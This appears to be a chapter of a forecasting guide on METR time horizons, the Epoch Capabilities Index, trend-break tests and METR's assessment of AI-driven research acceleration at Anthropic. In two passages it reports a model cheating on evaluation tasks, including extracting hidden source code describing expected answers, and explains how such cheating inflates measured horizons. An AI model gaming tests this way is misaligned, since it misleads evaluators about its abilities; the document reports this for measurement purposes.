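Hints look easier to adapt. A tester could replay the first part of a successful run and let the model continue from there, giving a larger hint by replaying more of the run. Van Adrichem and colleagues propose this but did not try it. They cite a study by Yu and colleagues that used the opening steps of successful runs to rank models that otherwise scored near zero as coding agents, but that study did not forecast the scores of larger models. The approach also requires at least one successful run, by a person or a stronger model, and for some of the most dangerous tasks there may be none that a tester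 can use.

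## Turning a capability trend into a date

To turn a forecast that an ability will emerge at 10²⁷ FLOP into a date, the forecaster must also predict when a developer will train a model with that much compute. The threshold falls over time, because better methods let later models reach the same score with less compute.

### From a compute threshold to a date

Suppose a fit to existing models puts the threshold at $R$ times the compute of the largest one. If the largest training runs grow by a factor $g$ each year, and better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given score by $a$ each year, the wait in years is

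$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g + \ln a}$$

Nobody knows either rate well. One estimate of $a$ comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which gives each model a capability score $z$ calculated from its benchmark results. Within a family of models that share a training recipe, this score rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute:

$$z = k \ln C + b$$

Here $k$ is the gain from compute and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms. Estimates of $k$ from three families of Meta's open Llama models averaged 0.168. Among the best models of their time, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6. But $k$ ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families, and the plausible values of $a$ run from 1 (no gain) to 50.

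Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that the compute used in the largest pretraining runs doubles about every nine months, which means it grows 2.5-fold a year. The Rosetta Stone figures suggest faster growth. The best models' scores rose by 0.55 a year, and subtracting 0.30 for algorithms leaves 0.25 for compute, which at the average $k$ corresponds to about 4.5-fold growth in compute a year. This calculation is rough because the 0.55 and 0.30 come from somewhat different sets of models.

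For a threshold at 100 times the compute of today's largest model, the wait would be:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Compute grows 2.5 times a year | Compute grows 4.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 years | 3.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 50 times | 11 months | 10 months |

Most of the spread comes from the algorithms. The formula also assumes that they save the same proportion of compute at every scale and on every task. The researchers did not have enough data to test the assumption about scale, and the one about tasks is doubtful, because a new training method may help a lot with mathematics and very little with anything else.

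Post-training (everything a developer does to a model after pretraining) and test-time compute (compute used while answering) further complicate the conversion, because either can make a model much better without more pretraining compute.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives some idea of how much test-time compute matters. It tested models on questions from 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning first. Under this restriction, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take a person about three minutes. Recent models that can reason and use tools have the same chance of completing software tasks that take a person several hours. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differ, but a threshold measured under one condition is clearly of little use for predicting performance under the other.

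Such gains are hard to convert into a steady yearly rate. A forum post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, argues that developers have recently made fast progress by scaling up reinforcement learning, and that progress will slow once this training takes up a sizable share of their compute. Some direct evidence also suggests that compute growth is a poor guide to the pace of progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and was confident that faster compute growth did not cause the recent speed-up in the progress of the company's models.

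### How a time horizon is estimated

A trend fitted directly to release dates includes all these influences, so the forecaster does not need to separate them but must assume that their combined pace will continue.

The best-known trend of this kind uses the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One task that takes about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and one that takes eight hours is to make a tool for testing trading strategies much faster.

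Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock. The length of a task, $t$, is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. (For 21 tasks without human attempts, the researchers estimated the length.) Each AI agent then tried every task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The steepness $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the success rate is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. An agent usually needs much less time for a task it can do.

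The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of $h$ against release date. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust this slope more than the horizon of any single model, because an unusually hard or easy set of tasks would shift every model's horizon in the same direction.

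METR has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), 157 come from HCAST (software and reasoning tasks), five come from RE-Bench (research-engineering problems), and 66 are software actions that take less than a minute. The suite is weakest on long tasks, because METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

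Success can also be hard to define. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored attempts to cheat.

### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

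Solving the logistic formula for a success rate of 80% gives

$$h_{80} = h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter. For an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours and $\beta = 1$, the curve gives:

| Success rate | Task length |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 90% | 33 minutes |
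| 99% | 3 minutes |

The 80% horizon doubled about as fast as the 50% horizon. If both keep doubling every seven months, the gap between them means that models will reach any given task length at 80% reliability 14 to 18 months after they reach it at 50%.

The bottom row of the table deserves little trust. METR points out that a curve with only two constants cannot fit the top and bottom of the success range separately, so even the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, and better results on very long tasks can lower it. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

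A different curve would give different values. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether success decays with a half-life. If the five-hour agent's success rate halved with every five hours of task length, its 80% horizon would be 1 hour 37 minutes and its 99% horizon about 4 minutes.

### From five hours to forty

If the horizon starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $T$ months, it reaches $H$ after

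$$t = T \log_2 \frac{H}{H_0}$$

We start from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. METR puts its horizon at 320 minutes, which we round to five hours. The long-run doubling time is seven months. Kwa and colleagues saw a doubling time of roughly four months from 2024 on, and METR later got 3.6 months for the same period with the original tasks and more models. The targets are a 40-hour working week and a 167-hour working month.

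| Doubling time | Horizon after 13 months (December 2026) | Time to 40 hours | Time to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 18 hours | 21 months (August 2027) | 35 months |
| 4 months | 48 hours | 12 months (November 2026) | 20 months |
| 3.6 months | 61 hours | 10.8 months (October 2026) | 18 months |

Going from 5 to 40 hours takes three doublings, so each month added to the doubling time delays the date by three months. The choice of trend affects the date more than anything else. On METR's enlarged suite, the doubling time since 2024 is even shorter, at 89 days, which would put the horizon at about 110 hours after 13 months.

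The starting value is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. If the true value were at the top of that range, the 40-hour date would be about eight months earlier with a seven-month doubling time, and five months earlier with a four-month one.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a real forecast from the same starting point. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because the recent trend might be faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

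All three horizons in the table's second column are too long for METR to measure well. METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) excludes models above that limit when fitting its trend lines, then extends the lines to 40, 167 and 2,000 hours and calls the resulting dates extrapolations. Its uncertainty bands come from resampling the models, so they don't include the uncertainty about the tasks.

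Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Someone who forecasts a 40-hour horizon should therefore say which tasks would show whether the forecast was right, though such tasks may not exist yet.

### Whether every doubling is equal

METR's method assumes that each doubling of task length lowers an agent's log-odds of success by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's data, with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of polynomial pieces, and required only that it never slope downwards:

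$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1 - p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

The constant $\alpha_j$ is the ability of system $j$. The function $f$, which is the same for all systems, converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for an AI.

The fitted $f$ is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, tasks that take a person half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. A system therefore needs only a small improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement, although both steps are tenfold and look the same size on METR's chart.

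To check that the spline wasn't just following noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the task families and predicted success on the rest. The spline did better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the two methods give nearly the same curves, so the reanalysis barely changes current horizon estimates.

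The model does not use release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian accept that horizons have grown exponentially. But doubling the horizon does not always mean the same gain in ability, which weakens the case for extending the trend to task lengths nobody has tested. The longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours, and beyond that $f$ could have another flat stretch or a steep one.

Suppose that difficulty rises by one unit per doubling of task length and that the best systems gain two units of ability a year. The horizon then takes 20 months to go from 16 to 167 hours. The same growth would take 4 months if difficulty rose by only 0.2 units per doubling over that range, and 41 months if it rose by 2 units. The measurements below 16 hours would be identical in all three cases.

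### What a horizon date leaves out

An employer can't treat the date for a 40-hour horizon as the date when AI can take over a week of somebody's work, because METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes during the task or resources are limited. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on both kinds, so in these data messiness only delays progress.

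People finish a task much faster when they already know the project. On a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. A five-hour horizon could therefore correspond to work that a maintainer finishes in 17 to 60 minutes.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further and argues that METR's chart badly misrepresents real work. It cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which agents manage much shorter research tasks than extrapolations of the chart predict. At 80% success, the horizon in OpenAI's data also grew much more slowly between June and October. These data come closer than any benchmark to measuring what most people want to know, which is how agents perform on real work. But they also have a selection problem, because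 employees choose which tasks to give an agent and may give it harder ones as it improves.

Horizons also differ greatly between domains. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. An agent with a five-hour horizon in software might manage only 3 to 7.5 minutes of such work. If both horizons doubled every four months, visual computer use would trail software by 21 to 27 months. By contrast, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that a similar analysis of chess programs would have given computers of the early 1990s a horizon of hours or days.

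Reliability is harder to judge than the 50% figure suggests. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would not help with many of its failures. A user could safely delegate the tasks in the first group if they could identify them beforehand, but the horizon doesn't show which tasks those are.

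Even short tasks can be hard to automate if they depend on context. Epoch AI gives the example of email. Most messages take a person far less than an hour to write, but a system may lack information about what its user discussed last week or whether he wants a job on offer.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities $\alpha_j$ directly, without converting them to minutes of human time. After rescaling, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, so one could read METR's chart as a general index of ability on software tasks.

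The Epoch Capabilities Index drops human time altogether, which lets it draw on many more benchmarks. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, with continuously updated data and a different numbering. The predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$S_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_b(z_m - d_b)}}$$

Here $z_m$ is the model's capability, $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $s_b$ is its slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted all three jointly to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Since only differences between capability and difficulty affect the scores, they fixed the scale by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

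Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put those benchmarks on one scale. Suppose an old model scores 88% on an easy benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1, so its capability is 2. It scores 27% on a hard benchmark with the same slope, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. A new model that scores 73% on the hard benchmark then has a capability of 4, although nobody tested it on the easy one.

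Extending the best models' growth of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) from GPT-5, at 2.65, gives about 4.4 by October 2028. To make that number easier to interpret, the researchers related capability to METR's horizons (in minutes):

$$h = e^{3.69z - 4.58}$$

The fit is fairly close ($R^2$ = 0.85) and implies that horizons double about every four months. The paper converts the 2028 forecast to a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be calendar weeks of 168 hours, because the formula turns a capability of 4.4 into about 1,900 hours, or most of a working year. The forecast therefore needs a unit conversion before it can be compared with a 167-hour working month.

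A single number also obscures each model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks are uncertain and probably too high, because few models score well on them yet. If they are too high, a forecaster who uses them to predict when a model will score 50% will pick too late a date.

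### From release date to an agent benchmark

An index says nothing about a particular test until the forecaster connects the two. Pimpale and colleagues did this in February 2025 with a two-step method. The first step is a straight line from release date $x$ to general capability $z$, and the second is a sigmoid from capability to the benchmark score $y$:

$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ez + f)}}$$

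They fitted the first step only to models that were the best available at release, because the aim was to forecast the frontier. They fitted the second step to every model with a score, assuming that the link between capability and score is the same for weak and strong models.

To measure capability, they used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. They chose Elo because almost every leading model had a public rating, while many lacked the benchmark scores needed for an alternative measure. That alternative had done slightly better in their tests on older data, with a typical error 1.3 points lower. One drawback of Elo is that a rating has meaning only relative to the other models in the pool.

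In an invented example, the best model's Elo rating is 1300 and rises by 100 points a year, and the log-odds of success on a benchmark are $0.02 \times (\text{Elo} - 1400)$. In 18 months the rating will be 1450 and the score will be 73%. A score of 90% requires a rating of 1510, which the best model will reach in 2.1 years, or in 1.4 years if ratings rise by 150 points a year instead.

The researchers tested 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and METR supplied scores for eight on RE-Bench. Besides the SWE-bench forecasts of 54% and 87% for January 2026, they predicted 55% on Cybench with a simple scaffold and 66% with the best public ones. On RE-Bench, where 1 is the experts' level, they predicted 0.73. They also estimated when models would reach a fixed score:

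| Target | Simple scaffold | Best public scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | January 2028 | March 2026 (95% interval October 2025 to September 2027) |
| 90% on Cybench | June 2027 | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| Score of 1 on RE-Bench | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) | No forecast |

On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of scaffold changes the forecast date by almost two years. The intervals extend further after the forecast date than before it, because a slower trend delays the date by more than an equally faster one brings it forward. This is also why the RE-Bench interval, which is based on the fewest models, extends to 2033.

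Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too conservative. Nearly all the models in their data had improved through larger or better pretraining, and OpenAI's o1 had just shown that models could also improve by using more compute while answering. The method has no term for this extra test-time compute. Their tests on past data could not show how much it would matter, because some covered only two months of later models.

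## Checking whether the trend has accelerated

Forecasters who calculate a date from a trend assume that growth will continue at the same rate. If the rate rose recently, a line fitted to the whole record is too shallow, and the usual measure of fit may not show the problem.

### How a close fit hides a faster pace

Suppose a time horizon starts at one minute and a forecaster measures it every month for five years. The horizon doubles every 7 months for the first 48 months, then every 4 months for the last 12. A single straight line fitted to the logarithms of all the measurements gives a doubling time of 6.5 months. Its R², the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for, is 0.99.

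| Month | Actual horizon | Fitted line | Actual ÷ fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 minute | 0.9 minutes | 1.16 |
| 24 | 10.8 minutes | 11.3 minutes | 0.95 |
| 48 | 1.9 hours | 2.5 hours | 0.79 |
| 60 | 15.5 hours | 8.9 hours | 1.74 |
| 72 (after the fit) | 124 hours | 32 hours | 3.9 |

If the faster growth lasts another year, the line's forecast is too low by a factor of 3.9.

R² compares the line's errors with the total variation in the data. This horizon grows by almost ten doublings in five years, so an error of 0.8 doublings at the end hardly lowers R². But a forecast depends much more on the latest data than on the early years.

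Measured in doublings, about two-fifths of the shortfall at month 72 is already present at month 60. A forecast that starts from the latest measured value and takes only its slope from the line would be too low by a factor of 2.2 instead of 3.9.

### Checks that reveal a change of pace

The easiest check is to plot the residuals, the differences between the actual values and the line. In this example they are positive up to month 18, negative from month 19 to month 51, and positive for the last nine months. If each residual were equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability of nine positive ones in a row would be about 0.2%. A U-shaped pattern like this one means growth has sped up.

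The forecaster can also refit the line to recent data only:

| Data used | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All 60 months | 6.5 months |
| Last 36 months | 5.8 months |
| Last 24 months | 5.1 months |
| Last 12 months | 4.0 months |

A steady fall like this is a warning that the trend may have accelerated, but estimates from short windows are sensitive to noise. With evenly spaced measurements, halving the window makes the standard error of the slope about 2.8 times as large. If each measurement is typically off by half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4, monthly data for the last year give a 95% interval of 3.1 to 5.6 months for the doubling time. If there is a new model to measure only every three months, the interval is 2.8 to 6.8 months, which barely excludes the old doubling time of 7 months.

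A breakpoint model uses all the data but lets the growth rate change once:

$$\log_2 h(t) = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\ t - \tau)$$

Here $h$ is the horizon, $b$ is the old growth rate in doublings per month, $\tau$ is the breakpoint, and $c$ is the change in the rate. In the example, $b$ is 1/7, $\tau$ is 48, and $c$ is 1/4 − 1/7, or about 0.107.

This model always fits at least as well as a straight line, because setting $c$ to zero gives the straight line back. A better fit to the same data is therefore no evidence of a break. The forecaster has to hide the latest points, fit both models to the rest, and compare their predictions. With only the first 54 months, the straight line is too low at month 60 by a factor of 2.2, while the breakpoint model is exactly right. (The invented data have no noise. With real data, six months after a break might not be enough to locate it.)

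Searching for the breakpoint also makes a false positive more likely. Someone who tests each of ten possible dates at the 5% level could have up to a 40% chance of finding a break in a series that has none. The true chance is lower because neighbouring dates give similar results, but it is still well above 5%. One way to correct for this is to simulate many series with a constant growth rate and the same noise, run the same search on each, and count how often it finds an improvement in fit as large as the one in the real data.

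A quicker remedy is to use the Bayesian information criterion, a standard penalty for extra constants. If both $c$ and $\tau$ count as extra constants, the breakpoint model scores better only if it reduces the sum of squared errors by more than a fraction $1 - n^{-2/n}$, where $n$ is the number of points. This threshold is 13% for the 61 monthly points above and 35% for a series of 11 models, which is closer to the amount of data AI forecasters usually have.

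### METR's doubling times

When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it published growth rates for several time windows on both the old and new tasks. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Models included | Original suite, 170 tasks | Enlarged suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

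On both suites, the doubling time is shorter for more recent windows. The first row also includes the recent models, so it understates the difference between the old pace and the new one. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at roughly threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since.

The enlarged suite makes the recent trend steeper even though the models are mostly the same. The estimated horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes when METR switched to the enlarged suite, and that of GPT-5, released 21 months later, rose from 138 to 214 minutes. Going by these two models alone, the doubling time was 5.2 months on the old suite and 3.6 months on the enlarged one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two trends measure slightly different things.

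The "since 2019" figure for the enlarged suite mixes old and new measurements, because METR reused its earlier values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. If the new tasks would have lowered those values as they lowered GPT-4's, the doubling time on the enlarged suite would be shorter than 196 days. A forecaster checking for acceleration should therefore compare periods within one suite. Both suites show acceleration. Switching to the enlarged suite raises the growth rate since 2024 by only 23%, while starting in 2024 instead of 2019 raises the rate on the original tasks by 80%.

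Later models allow a fairer test, because Kwa and colleagues had already reported both the seven-month trend and the faster one of about four months in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, has a horizon of 60 minutes on the enlarged suite. A year later, the horizon would be 3.3 hours on the seven-month trend and 8 hours on the four-month trend. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. That favours the faster trend but doesn't quite rule out the slower one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval goes up to 106 minutes, and from there the slower trend would reach 5.8 hours, which is inside the interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

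### Accelerations that come from the measurement

Opus 4.6 also shows how a test that is too easy can make progress appear to speed up. Its estimated horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Lee points out that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could hardly set an upper limit on its ability, and the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. Inferring a change of pace from a residual at the end of a series therefore requires an error bar for that residual.

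In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements again. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that require judgment. One such task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Longer tasks reduce the problem of saturation, but adding them changes the suite again, so a forecaster should compare the new horizons only with older models' horizons on the same tasks.

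Cheating can also change a trend's slope if newer models do it more often. Suppose a model honestly completes 40% of tasks of a certain length and passes another 20% by cheating. With a steepness of 1, counting the cheating as success makes the horizon 2.25 times as long, which is nearly five months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR removed or changed some tasks in January partly because they were easy to pass by cheating. Any comparison over time has to score runs that involve cheating by the same rule throughout.

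Errors in the human times affect the estimated horizons more than their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for failed human attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried, and tasks whose length METR had estimated. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor raises or lowers every horizon by that factor, so the doubling time stays the same.

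An error that grows with task length would change the slope. METR may have introduced one by giving the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this. Suppose horizons appear to grow from 1 to 16 hours in 16 months, a doubling time of four months. If the people who did the one-hour tasks would need 32 hours for the 16-hour tasks, the true doubling time is 3.2 months.

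The uneven scale that Nguyen and Fithian found could also cause a false acceleration, but it does not fit the timing in the figures Lee gives. Because tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, a system that improves steadily will seem to speed up while its horizon crosses that range. In Lee's figures, growth was slower in that range than after it. Horizons went from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, a doubling time of 6.3 months, and then to 12 hours in 14 months, a doubling time of 3.4 months. Correcting for the uneven scale would therefore make the later acceleration larger, although this rests on three models.

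### Epoch's break in 2024

The trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, steepens at about the same time. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI used data up to December 2025 and estimated that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This agreement makes it less likely that the acceleration is an artefact of METR's tasks, but both trends include many of the same models, so an unusually good run of releases would affect both.

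Epoch AI also tested four metrics separately and found that progress accelerated on three but not on the fourth, WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, models write programs for unusual machine-learning problems without access to external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at this setting, which may explain why progress did not speed up.

It also warns that WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. With a year of data on either side of the break in the invented series, a test that compares the two slopes would detect the change from 7 to 4 months only about 30% of the time. This assumes a measurement every three months, with an error of half a doubling in each. The WeirdML result is therefore weak evidence that the pace of progress there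 stayed the same.

The three metrics that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. Someone forecasting scores on a benchmark of legal advice or laboratory planning has no good reason to apply the faster rate without evidence from that field.

### METR's study of Anthropic

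A separate claim is that a second acceleration began at one company, Anthropic, in about October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the team had four researchers. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic denied a few of their requests for data.

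Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

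The baseline for converting this into a doubling time should be about four months, because nearly all of the earlier period comes after the break of April 2024, when horizons were already doubling at that rate. If AECI rises in line with the logarithm of the horizon, and Anthropic's models followed that trend, growth at 1.9 times the rate means a doubling time of 2.1 months, with a range of 1.4 to 2.7. Applying the 1.9 to the old seven-month trend would give 3.7 months, but this would mistake the first acceleration for the second.

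METR lists reasons why the estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, and progress on other work may be slower. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually low. If a normal rate would have been a quarter higher, the speed-up would be 1.5 times instead of 1.9. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects on real work.

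#### What unreleased models add

Much of the case for acceleration depends on models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had data on three recent internal models, whose training ended between July and October 2026. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7 times, and including the newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9 times. The blog thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and that the rate was otherwise unchanged, but that argument no longer works once the internal models are included.

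Including internal models makes a trend more current but can distort it. Suppose a developer improves at a constant rate and releases each model three months after training ends. If a forecaster dates the older models by release and the newest, still internal model by the end of training, the last 12 months on the chart will contain 15 months of progress, so progress will appear 25% faster than it was. Forecasters should use the same kind of date for every model.

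#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR accepts that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment much more than is ideal. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

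Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Mother Jones also reports the objection that METR depends on the company's cooperation for access. I would treat the 1.9 as a careful estimate that no outsider has been able to reproduce, and give it less weight in a forecast than a trend with public data.

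### Reinforcement learning, AI assistance and catching up

The usual explanation for the acceleration of 2024 is reinforcement learning, which is easiest to apply where a computer can check the answers. That fits the fact that the gains were concentrated in programming and mathematics. The dates fit less well, because Epoch's estimated breakpoint is eight months before the release of o1, which Lee calls OpenAI's first reasoning model. But with so few models, that estimate can easily be off by several months.

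METR thinks that most of the current acceleration at Anthropic probably comes from using AI in research, but that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Infobae reports that METR puts AI's share at about 80%, with great uncertainty. If 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

Direct evidence of how much AI helps is easy to find, but it is hard to interpret. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and faster individuals do not speed up the whole company by the same factor. For example, a researcher who writes code ten times as fast may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

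The amount of code merged is a firmer measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, fed the figure into several economic models, and all of them implied that a researcher's output had more than doubled. He assumed that each line was as useful as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

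More ordinary causes may also explain part of the speed-up. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading developers. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding that training compute did not grow faster, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

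The frontier can accelerate even if no developer changes its pace. If one company leads and another improves faster from behind, the best available score rises at the first company's rate until the second overtakes it, and then at the second's. Similarly, total revenue growth can accelerate as a faster-growing company makes up more of the total. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the combined revenue growth of frontier companies as 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. A forecaster should therefore fit each developer's trend separately before concluding that the whole field has sped up.

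### OpenAI's research tasks

If AI assistance were transforming research, one would expect agents to complete more of the work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its coding agents succeed on their own at its researchers' tasks:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied by type of work, with 79% on tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% on tasks that involved launching them, and 25% on tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

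Naam reads such data as evidence against the steep forecasts. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks. Horizons inferred from the Epoch index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of that gap is expected, because METR times people who are new to a project. His claim that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly between June and October is more relevant to whether the trend has accelerated.

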